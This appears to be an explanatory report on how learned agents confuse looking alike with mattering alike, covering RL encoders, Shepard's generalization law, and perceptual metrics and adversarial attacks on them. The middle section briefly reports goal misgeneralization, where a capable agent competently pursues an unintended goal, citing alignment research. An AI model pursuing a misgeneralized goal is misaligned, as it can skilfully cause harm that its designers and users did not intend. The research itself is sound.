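# When perceptual similarity diverges from consequence similarity in learned agents

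## Looking alike and mattering alike

Perceptual similarity is how alike two inputs look. People can judge it by eye, and programs can measure it from pixels or from the internal features of a neural network. Consequence similarity is how alike two situations are in the rewards and future situations that follow from each available action. The two usually go together, and learning from examples depends on this. For example, a berry that looks like yesterday's edible berry is probably edible. When the two diverge, a machine that has learned from examples may apply the wrong behaviour in a new situation, because it treats a new input much like the inputs it represents as similar.

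A car with a forward camera might face three scenes: an open road in sunshine, the same road under snow, and a wall across the road printed with a full-size picture of the sunny road. A program that compares the images pixel by pixel will group the sunny road with the printed wall and separate both from the snowy road. A passenger who wants to arrive will group the two real roads together, because a car that keeps to its lane gets through on both but hits the wall.

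### Agents, encoders and distance

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in an observation and picks an action. For the car, the observation might be a camera frame and the action a steering angle plus some pressure on the brake. After each action the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard aim, which is to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return. The return from time $t$ is

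$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It shrinks later rewards, so that one arriving 40 steps from now counts for only $\gamma^{40}$ of its face value. The expected return from a state is that state's value.

A state is the full condition of the world, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the sensors. From the right distance, a single frame of the printed wall and a single frame of the road could be almost the same observation of two very different states, and no processing would separate them. Echchahed and Castro describe a common remedy, which is to give the agent its last several observations together. If the camera is moving, the agent can then tell a flat picture from a deep scene, because in a deep scene near objects shift across the image faster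 than far ones.

A camera frame holds far more numbers than a policy needs. An encoder $\phi$ turns the observation $o$ into a shorter list of numbers, its representation $x = \phi(o)$, which the policy takes as input instead of the image. Each representation is a point in space, so we can measure how far apart two observations are, for instance by the straight-line distance between their points. In Echchahed and Castro's example of a simulated car in a busy city, the representation should leave out the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside tree, but keep traffic lights, pedestrians and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

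If the encoder gives two observations exactly the same representation, the policy has nothing left to tell them apart with and must respond identically. If the representations are merely close, the responses will usually be close too, because the network that reads them is a continuous function. A Lipschitz bound makes this exact:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K \, d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, such as a predicted value, $d$ is distance, and $K$ is a constant limiting how fast the output can change with distance. If $K$ is small, neighbours get nearly equal predictions whether or not their images look alike, but a very large $K$ means the bound barely constrains the predictions.

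Nearby representations tend to receive similar actions, but not always. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) prove in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* that a deterministic policy with discrete actions over a connected state space can be continuous only if it picks the same action everywhere. A car that brakes in some states and not in others must therefore have a boundary where almost identical representations lead to opposite actions. We can require that the encoder place this boundary where the consequences change.

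Le Lan and colleagues also use a toy world of five states to show how the choice of distance affects generalization. With a distance that isolates every state, nothing learned in one state carries over to another. A distance that groups all five together generalizes easily but inaccurately. A distance that groups states by their long-term dynamics falls between these extremes. They use the term "behavioural metrics" for distances built from rewards and from what follows each state. Consequence similarity is the everyday idea behind these metrics.

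### Four combinations and two errors

Two situations can look alike or not, and matter alike or not, which gives four combinations. The driving scenes fill all of them.

| | Consequences alike | Consequences different |
|---|---|---|
| Look alike | The sunny road now and a moment later | The sunny road and the printed wall |
| Look different | The sunny road and the snowy road | The snowy road and the printed wall |

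An encoder that relies on appearance does no harm when similarity in appearance matches similarity in consequences. A mismatch can lead to two opposite mistakes. Over-sensitivity is responding differently to two inputs whose relevant consequences are the same, as when a car that drives well in sunshine wanders out of its lane in snow. Over-invariance is responding the same way to two inputs whose relevant consequences differ, as when the car drives at a wall as though it were road.

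The contrast between looking alike and mattering alike comes from work on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. Their definitions compare a classifier $D$ with an oracle $o$, such as a human judge, that gives the true label. When an image $x$ is changed to $x^*$, the classifier is too sensitive if $o(x) = o(x^*)$ but $D(x) \neq D(x^*)$, and too invariant if $o(x) \neq o(x^*)$ but $D(x) = D(x^*)$. For an agent, consequences replace the oracle's labels as the standard for which changes matter.

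When an encoder merges road and wall, the error is harder to repair than when it keeps a useless difference, such as the colour of the trees. With more training data, the policy can learn to ignore the colour of the trees, but no later training of the policy alone can recover the difference between road and wall. Over-sensitivity is still dangerous, because it can make a car stop dead on a snowy motorway.

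### Alike for what purpose?

Consequence similarity is defined only relative to a task, a reward and a time horizon. For example, sunny and snowy roads are close to equivalent if the reward covers only staying in lane. They differ if it also covers stopping behind the car in front, because a car takes longer to stop on snow, which changes the right speed.

The horizon matters as much as the reward. Suppose the wall is 100 metres ahead and the car travels at 25 metres per second, making ten decisions a second. The crash is then 40 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its penalty is discounted to about 1.5 percent of its full size, and the wall scarcely differs from open road. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the figure is about 67 percent. The available actions matter too. If the car brakes hard in time, it stops unharmed in front of the wall, just as it would on the empty road, so the two scenes look alike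 if we compare only braking and differ only if the car drives on.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, define relevance in the same way. A detail is relevant if it affects the present reward, or if it affects something later that in turn affects reward. For their highway driver, the direction of the road and the positions of other cars are relevant, and clouds are not. A weather forecaster looking at the same photograph would keep the clouds. Two states are bisimilar if they have matching rewards and matching futures under every action. "Pixels can change, but bisimilarity will stay the same," they write. The idea also applies to agents that don't learn from rewards. A car trained to copy human drivers may never receive one, but the people who test it can still say which outcomes count.

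Perceptual similarity is usually measured without specifying a purpose. In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, Carstensen, Favila and Frankland reanalysed data in which people had scored pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), with no purpose given in the scale. Perceptual similarity also depends on how it is measured. After averaging image pairs into bins, Carstensen and colleagues found that distances inside 24 vision networks explained about 87 percent of the variance in distances derived from the human ratings, while pixel differences explained 8 percent.

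### Shepard's consequential region

In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed an explanation of why looks are a guide to outcomes even if they carry no purpose. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) restates it. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Other berries of that kind will have the same effect, and together they occupy a region of "psychological space", where distance stands for how different things seem to the animal. Shepard calls this the consequential region. The animal knows that the region contains the berry it ate, but not the region's exact position, size or shape. When it finds a new berry, it has to estimate the probability that a region containing the old berry also contains the new one.

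Suppose the region lies along a single dimension, such as darkness of colour, and is a stretch of length $s$ that covers the old berry but is otherwise placed at random. It also covers a new berry at distance $d$ with probability $(s-d)/s$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $s$. The animal does not know $s$, so it averages over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the probability that the new berry is harmful is 1 at distance zero, 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance 3. The curve drops steeply and then flattens. Shepard showed that almost any reasonable assumption about the region's size gives roughly an exponential decay, $g(d) = e^{-d/k}$, where $k$ depends on the expected size, and that assuming the least prior knowledge gives exactly that curve. Data from pigeons and people responding to pure colours fit it closely.

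On this account, generalization is an inference about consequences, with perceived closeness as the evidence. Shepard stresses that it is "not a failure of discrimination": someone who can tell a red apple from a green one still expects to be able to eat both. Perceived closeness can also mislead. The region of things that share a consequence can have a sharp edge, so that only one of two very similar plants makes a toxin, and it can include things that look quite different, as the region for dogs does. Carstensen and colleagues give the example of a bird that has been stung by a bumblebee. It does well to avoid whatever resembles a bumblebee, but it therefore misses out on the harmless hoverfly.

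*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports a significant correlation between people's ratings of similarity and of generalization for natural images, though the strength of the correlation varied considerably across domains.

Experience can bring perceptual similarity closer to consequence similarity. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan implemented the theory in a small neural network with 20 inputs ordered like musical pitches. The theory predicts that as a learner finds out which stimuli have the consequence, its generalization curve will move towards the true probabilities. They also trained the network on ten successive responses, rewarding each for the same five neighbouring inputs. When they then taught it a new response to a single input, that response generalized less across the boundary between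 those five inputs and the rest. Repeated consequences had stretched the space at that boundary, though much more slowly than the network learned the responses.

Shepard assumes that natural selection has shaped psychological space so that the regions that matter to an animal are not, on average, squashed or elongated in any direction. This assumption is the weak point when the theory is applied to a learned agent. Shepard and Kannappan compare the mapping into psychological space to the mapping from a network's inputs to its hidden units, which is an encoder's job. But an encoder's space comes from its training set and training objective. If neither made the difference between a road and a picture of a road matter, the theory gives no reason to expect the encoder to keep them apart.

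### Failing badly and failing capably

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use. It is an appearance shift when only the look of scenes changes and the right action stays the same, as in a driving agent's first winter, if we consider only steering. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has crafted to make a model misclassify it. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right, such as blue sky above a grey strip as a sign of open road. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the resulting decision rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Dangerous misgeneralization is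 any generalization error, of perception, action or goal, that leads to serious harm.

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently, or because it competently does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these capability generalization failure and goal misgeneralization. In their best-known demonstration, a game-playing agent that had always found its coin at the end of the level ran skilfully to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The reward was correct throughout, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even a perfectly specified goal does not rule out goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states,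 whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. Those accidents can still be serious, for example when the agent is driving a car at motorway speed.

The crash into the printed wall is hard to classify by watching it, because the car may steer well right up to the impact. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) restricts the term to cases where the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and a car that cannot detect the wall lacks one of them. If the car braked when given the true distance to the wall, the fault would lie in perception. If it still drove on, it would look more like an agent pursuing the goal "follow whatever resembles a lane".

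The right repair depends on whether the error is in the agent's model of the world or in its estimate of reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the agent's estimate of reward is systematically wrong, better predictions will only help it plan towards the wrong goal.

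In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran 2025 language models many times on the same tasks and split their error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted, so Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An error of similarity need not fit either description. If a car's planner uses an encoder that merges wall and road, the car could hit every such wall in the same way, which would be pure bias without any wrong goal. Averaging over repeated runs reduced the variance share in their experiments, but it would not prevent these crashes, because the error would be the same in every run.

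## How perceptual similarity is measured

To tell whether an encoder groups scenes by appearance or by consequences, we need to measure how similar the scenes look. The simplest measures compare two images pixel by pixel. More recent ones compare the features a neural network extracts from each image, and researchers tune these measures on people's judgments of which images look alike.

### Pixels and local structure

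Pixel distance lines up two images of the same size, subtracts each pixel from its counterpart, squares the differences and averages them. The result is the mean squared error, or MSE. Engineers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

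Suppose a photograph shows a distant fence whose slats are each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If we shift the photograph sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, but every pixel changes by 1, so the MSE is 1, the largest possible value, and the PSNR is 0 decibels. A uniform grey image with the value 0.5 has an MSE of only 0.25 against the original and a PSNR of about 6 decibels. By pixel distance, the original photograph is therefore closer to the grey image than to the shifted copy.

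The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. *Wanderland* (2025), which describes a simulator for robots, gives the usual formula. For windows $a$ and $b$ it is a product of two fractions:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2 m_a m_b + \epsilon_1}{m_a^2 + m_b^2 + \epsilon_1} \times \frac{2 v_{ab} + \epsilon_2}{v_a + v_b + \epsilon_2}$$

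Here $m$ is the mean of a window, $v$ its variance, $v_{ab}$ the covariance between the two windows, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1. The grey card is again closer to the original fence than the shifted fence is. The original and shifted fences have the same mean and variance, but one is white wherever the other is black, so their covariance is negative and the score is about −1. The grey card has no pattern and scores about 0.

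### LPIPS step by step

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. It compares images through a network that has already learned another task, such as AlexNet or VGG, which classify photographs. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the output of several layers. Each output is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. A channel responds to a particular pattern, such as a slanted edge.
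2. Rescale the list at each position to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the channels remain.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
4. Square these numbers and add them up.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then sum over the layers.

As a formula,

$$D(a,b) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \sum_{c} \big( w_{lc} \, (a_{lpc} - b_{lpc}) \big)^2$$

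where $a_{lpc}$ is the rescaled number for image $a$ at layer $l$, position $p$ and channel $c$, $b_{lpc}$ is the same for image $b$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer's grid, and $w_{lc}$ is the weight of the channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the first image produces the values (3, 4) and the second produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by 5 rescales them to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their difference is (−0.2, 0.2). With channel weights of 1 and 0.5, the difference becomes (−0.2, 0.1), and its squares add up to 0.05. If the grid has four positions and the other three match exactly, the layer contributes 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. If the second image had produced (6, 8) instead, the distance at that position would have been zero, because rescaling removes differences in overall strength.

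The effect shows up in driving scenes. *DriveWild3R* (2026), a method for reconstructing streets from several recorded drives, uses a code to set the lighting of the rendered image. Changing only this code changed PSNR by 0.6 to 0.8 decibels but LPIPS by only about 0.01. Because the last step of LPIPS averages over positions, a difference confined to a few of them barely changes the total, so a child stepping into the road far ahead may count for less than a change of texture across the whole scene.

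### Which of two, and which of three

The channel weights come from human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues made two distorted copies of each 64-by-64-pixel image patch, for example by blurring one and warping the other, and asked people which copy was closer to the original. The dataset holds about 484,000 of these choices, each made in about three seconds. In another, much smaller test, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same.

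People often disagree on such questions, which limits how well any metric can score. If four people in five choose the first copy, two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Across the test sets, the human score was 73.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pixel distance scored 63.2 percent and SSIM 63.1, while AlexNet's features scored 68.9 without tuning on the judgments. AlexNet's features therefore closed about half of the gap between pixel distance and the human score.

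Tuning the networks on human judgments added little. When Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted only the channel weights and left the rest of the network fixed, agreement with human judgments on the output of real image-processing programs rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. When they tuned the whole network, performance on those images fell. Networks with random weights did hardly better than the older metrics, but networks trained without any labels did about as well as trained classifiers. Zhang, Isola and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity may be a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world.

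Another common test shows three pictures and asks for the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on surface features such as background colour and texture. To get a model's choice, researchers calculate a similarity $S$ for each of the three pairs, usually the dot product of the two representations. The odd one out is the picture that is not in the most similar pair. The probability that the model groups a given pair together is $e^{S}$ for that pair divided by the sum of $e^{S}$ over all three pairs. If the similarities are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish and 0 for cat and starfish, the model picks the starfish with probability 0.67.

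The two tests measure different kinds of similarity. Two distorted copies of one image patch can differ only in details such as blur or colour. Pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish differ in almost everything, so people tend to judge their similarity by what kind of thing each picture shows.

### DreamSim

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) studied similarity at a level between these two. They argue that LPIPS misses differences in layout, pose and content because it compares patches. They used an image generator to make sets of three pictures from the same short prompt. All three might show a dog, for example, but in different poses or from different angles. People then chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains about 20,000 of the 100,000 candidate sets, each judged by at least six people who all agreed.

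The DreamSim metric joins the features of three large vision networks into one long list and measures the angle between the lists for two images. Before tuning, it agreed with the human choice 90.8 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks so that the chosen picture moved closer to the reference and the rejected one moved away, which raised agreement to 96.2 percent. This score is not directly comparable to the 69 percent for LPIPS, because NIGHTS contains only cases on which people were unanimous, whereas the patch dataset also includes cases on which they disagreed.

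DreamSim gives most weight to foreground objects, and it responds more than LPIPS to people and other countable things and less to broad areas such as sky and road. This suits image search but may understate differences that matter to a driver, such as whether the road ahead is wet or ends at a ditch.

### Fooling the metric

Perceptual metrics that agree closely with people on ordinary images do not agree as closely on deliberately altered ones. LPIPS and DreamSim are smooth functions of the pixels, so anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the distance. An attacker can repeat this calculation, adjusting the pixels each time, until two similar images have a large distance or two different ones have a small distance. This also matters to researchers who use a perceptual distance to limit how much an attacker may change an image.

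In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked several metrics on NIGHTS. They changed only the reference picture, by at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, looking for a change that would flip the metric's choice between the other two pictures. They then tried to prevent these flips with adversarial training, starting from CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match images with captions. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image.

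| Metric | Agreement with people, unaltered (%) | Agreement under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| R-LPIPS, a hardened LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| The same, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 |

An agreement of 0.5 percent is far below guessing, so the attacker could control DreamSim's choice almost every time. Croce and colleagues also describe ordinary LPIPS as open to such attacks, and even the hardened version failed on most images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it raised agreement from 87.2 to 92.3 percent. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that tiny changes can disturb, and that the remaining features have more to do with shape and meaning. However, the same networks became less accurate at classifying ordinary images.

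The improvement also depended on the kind of image. On the small patches that Zhang, Isola and colleagues used, the adversarially trained CLIP in the fourth row of the table agreed with people 74.1 percent of the time before the attack and 26.8 percent under it. In a more practical test, Croce and colleagues built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the metric, the filter caught 95.6 percent of unsafe images before an attack with changes of up to 8/255, and 5.4 percent after it. With an adversarially trained CLIP, it caught 92.2 percent before the attack and 75.0 percent after.

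These attacks all exploit over-sensitivity, in which an imperceptible change to the picture greatly changes the metric's output. A metric could resist all of them and still be over-invariant, for example by representing red and green lights almost identically.

### Do human judgments make better encoders?

If people's sense of similarity is a good guide to the world, training an encoder on it might improve its performance on other tasks. In 2023 the evidence for this was correlational. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. Models that agreed more with people performed better on unusual photographs and on drawings of familiar objects, even after correcting for accuracy on ordinary photographs. When learning from a few examples, however, both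 the most and the least human-like models did better than those in the middle. They had predicted this pattern from information theory, because a learner can reverse the answers of a teacher who is nearly always wrong but learns nothing from one who is right half the time.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested the effect by tuning six vision models on NIGHTS. The tuned models counted objects more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons. On images of simple shapes, for example, CLIP's average error fell from 1.09 objects to 0.81. The tuned models were also better at dividing images into labelled regions in 16 of 20 comparisons, and at estimating depth in 27 of 36.

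Tuning on NIGHTS mostly worsened the models' classification of natural images. OpenCLIP's accuracy at recognizing cat and dog breeds, for example, fell from 90.4 to 83.7 percent. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the tuning hurts fine-grained tasks because images that look alike may belong to different categories. In this report's terms, it may have pushed the encoder towards over-invariance. Five of the six models also became less accurate at judging the distance to a vehicle in photographs from the KITTI driving dataset, although depth estimates on other datasets mostly improved. DINO's accuracy on the KITTI task fell from 72.6 to 66.2 percent.

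The effect of tuning also depended on which judgments were used. When Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same number of examples from THINGS, a collection of odd-one-out choices about everyday objects, performance at counting and image search got worse. Tuning on judgments of distorted patches made little difference. Even with NIGHTS, image search improved at first but began to decline after about 1,000 training steps.

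The THINGS dataset has 4.7 million human choices but only 1,854 images, and a large network tuned on so few images soon overfits and loses earlier skills. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues avoided this by freezing a strong vision model and training only a small adapter on top of it to imitate the human choices, including how uncertain people were. They used the adapted model as a "teacher" to label ten million new sets of three images, drawn from more than a million photographs. They then tuned other models on this new dataset, called AligNet.

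Before tuning, a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds. After tuning, it placed lizards near other animals. On a new set of odd-one-out questions about broadly different categories, the classifier's agreement with people rose from 36 percent, barely above guessing, to 66 percent. The tuned models also did better at tasks unrelated to rating similarity. Given a single labelled example of each class, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks where the test images show different subtypes of a category than the training images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

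AligNet shows that human judgments can reduce an encoder's reliance on colour and background, which should help when these change but the right action stays the same. But its tests only covered what an image shows, not how to act on it. A horse behind a fence and a horse in the road belong to the same category at every level of the human hierarchy, even though a driver would need to respond to them differently.

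### From pictures to policies

Developers often test driving and robot policies in simulated scenes built from camera recordings, and use image metrics to check that the scenes look real. *Cam2Sim* (2026), for instance, replayed a real drive from 3,144 viewpoints. Replacing the standard graphics of the CARLA driving simulator with a reconstruction of the real scene lowered LPIPS from 0.757 to 0.488. For safety, it matters whether a policy also behaves more as it would on the road when the image metrics improve.

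*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) ran an object detector on real driving images and on rendered copies, measured how well the two sets of detections agreed, and compared this agreement with four image metrics. LPIPS and FID, which compares whole collections of images, correlated more strongly with the detector's agreement than PSNR and SSIM did. For perception, then, metrics based on network features are a better guide than metrics based on pixels. However, the correlation used averages over whole driving sequences, and a pedestrian who vanishes from a few rendered frames would hardly affect an average. A detector also doesn't steer, so its agreement doesn't show whether a car would drive the same way on both sets of images.

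*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) runs an end-to-end planner, a network that maps sensor input directly to a planned path, on both real and rendered views. It scores both the planned paths and the planner's internal map of the scene, and warns that map accuracy does not directly reflect the errors that matter for planning. It uses LPIPS separately, to compare rendering methods, so its results do not show that a lower LPIPS means better agreement between planned paths.

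Robotics researchers have a more direct measure. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a coefficient that correlates agents' performance in simulation with their performance in reality, without comparing images. *DREAM* (2026) tested three kinds of robot policy on two tasks, putting blocks in a bowl and packing fruit, and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in reality, but the ranking of the policies was correct. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also checks whether policies fail under the same disturbances in simulation and reality, such as a changed layout or a reworded instruction. This matters more for safety than an average success rate, because policies can succeed equally often in two scenes but fail in quite different ways.

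None of these results shows that LPIPS or DreamSim predicts how a policy will act. One could test this by degrading a simulated scene in small steps and recording the image metric and the policy's collisions at each step.

### No task and no stakes

A more basic reason to doubt that a perceptual metric could stand in for consequences is that similarity depends on what the comparison is for. Zhang, Isola and colleagues ask, for example, whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. They used small patches partly to keep purpose out of the judgments, and Fu and colleagues looked for judgments that are "cognitively impenetrable", meaning quick, automatic and the same for everyone. Both choices make the data more consistent, but they also remove the effect of purpose, which a driver needs to take into account.

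Suppose the reference picture shows a junction with a red traffic light. One alternative shows the same junction a moment later, with the light green. The other shows a different junction, at night and in the rain, with a red light. Nearly everyone would say the first alternative looks closer to the reference, but a driver would say the second calls for the same action. Collecting more votes on which looks closer would make the metric rank the first as closer more reliably, and that ranking is wrong for driving.

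A metric tuned to particular users still measures similarity of appearance, not of consequences. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLPIPS* that LPIPS uses the same scale for everyone, whether a user cares about colour, composition or content. They asked 20 people to recreate target images with an image generator and rank the results by similarity to the target. Refitting a small set of LPIPS weights to these rankings improved the metric's agreement with people. But the participants were still ranking appearance, and ranking badly had no consequences for them. A metric that rated the printed wall and the open road as very similar would be accurate by this standard, because people who only had to compare the two pictures would do the same.

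## What trained networks group together, and why

When people pick the odd one out of three pictures, they mostly go by what kind of thing each picture shows. Researchers can give a trained network the same task and compare how it groups the pictures with how people do.

### One task for people and networks

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this with the objects in THINGS. The human data were the dataset's 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. They showed it 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object, and recorded the output of the layer just before the final classification. They used dot products of these outputs to determine the network's choices. The photographs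 form about 2.3 trillion possible triplets, so they simulated choices for a random 20 million.

They then looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict each set of choices. Each image gets a non-negative weight on every dimension, and the fitting method pushes most weights towards zero. The similarity of two images is the product of their weights on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "green and round", and a lime has weights (2, 1), a banana (2, 0) and a green ball (0, 1). The lime's similarity is 4 to the banana and 1 to the ball, so the ball is the odd one out. If the 1s and 2s were swapped, the lime would pair with the ball instead.

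The human choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's choices yielded 70. Each set captured more than 80 percent of the variance in similarity between images. Two raters looked at the highest-scoring images on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning, an appearance, or both. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as food or technology. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic". The raters could not classify five of the human dimensions and six of the network's. There were only two raters, but a separate check with a text model showed a similar visual bias.

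The raters also judged four other networks, which the study's 2024 preprint lists as ResNet50, DenseNet, CLIP and Barlow Twins. All four had a larger share of visual or mixed dimensions than people did. The earlier layers of VGG-16 were even more visual.

Some of VGG-16's dimensions looked very human. When Mahner and colleagues altered the colour, shape or background of an image, its scores on the dimensions mostly changed as expected from the labels. But the network's similarities between objects had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's similarities for the same objects. Even a dimension that seemed to represent animals was only an approximation of its human counterpart. A label based on a dimension's highest-scoring images can therefore make the network's grouping seem more human than it is.

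### What newer networks share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, applied a similar method to 162 vision models. They described each model by 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. People then labelled about 1,000 representative dimensions. They labelled 80 percent of the most widely shared dimensions as semantic or mixed, and could recognize no pattern in 78 percent of the least shared. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, also found that the dimensions shared across networks include high-level meaning as well as low-level image statistics.

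Diverse networks converge on kinds of object, but the idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones to which images a model treated as similar. Mahner and colleagues predicted human odd-one-out choices correctly 42 percent of the time using only the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions, and 37 percent of the time using the other half. Chance is 33 percent. The images mostly showed single everyday objects, so the results may not apply to scenes with many objects, such as a busy street.

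Models that handle language seem to group things more like people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. Each model's choices yielded 66 easily interpreted dimensions that aligned strongly with the human ones. They included meanings, such as "animal-related", and visual features, such as "fine-grained pattern". Both models are several generations old. Their choices also reflect all the processing behind an answer, whereas VGG-16's choices came directly from distances in one layer.

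### The rise and fall of texture bias

For several years, the standard account of how networks group images was texture bias, meaning that they rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and 17.2 percent for VGG-16, another CNN.

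The networks probably relied on texture because small patches of surface were often enough to classify the training images, so learning whole shapes brought little extra benefit. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified images by shape 81 percent of the time.

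Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge this diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the combined images also filled the background, which gave it an advantage over shape. The people in the experiment chose their answers from icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time, either by smoothing away texture or by cutting the image into a grid of tiles and shuffling them. A coarse grid breaks up an object's overall shape but leaves its parts recognizable, while a fine grid breaks up the parts too. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

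| | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 |

The older network performed fairly well when texture was removed but failed when the small parts of objects were removed. Modern training more than doubled its score on the fine shuffle without changing its architecture, and CLIP scored almost the same as people on all three tests. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because modern training uses distortions similar to those in the tests.

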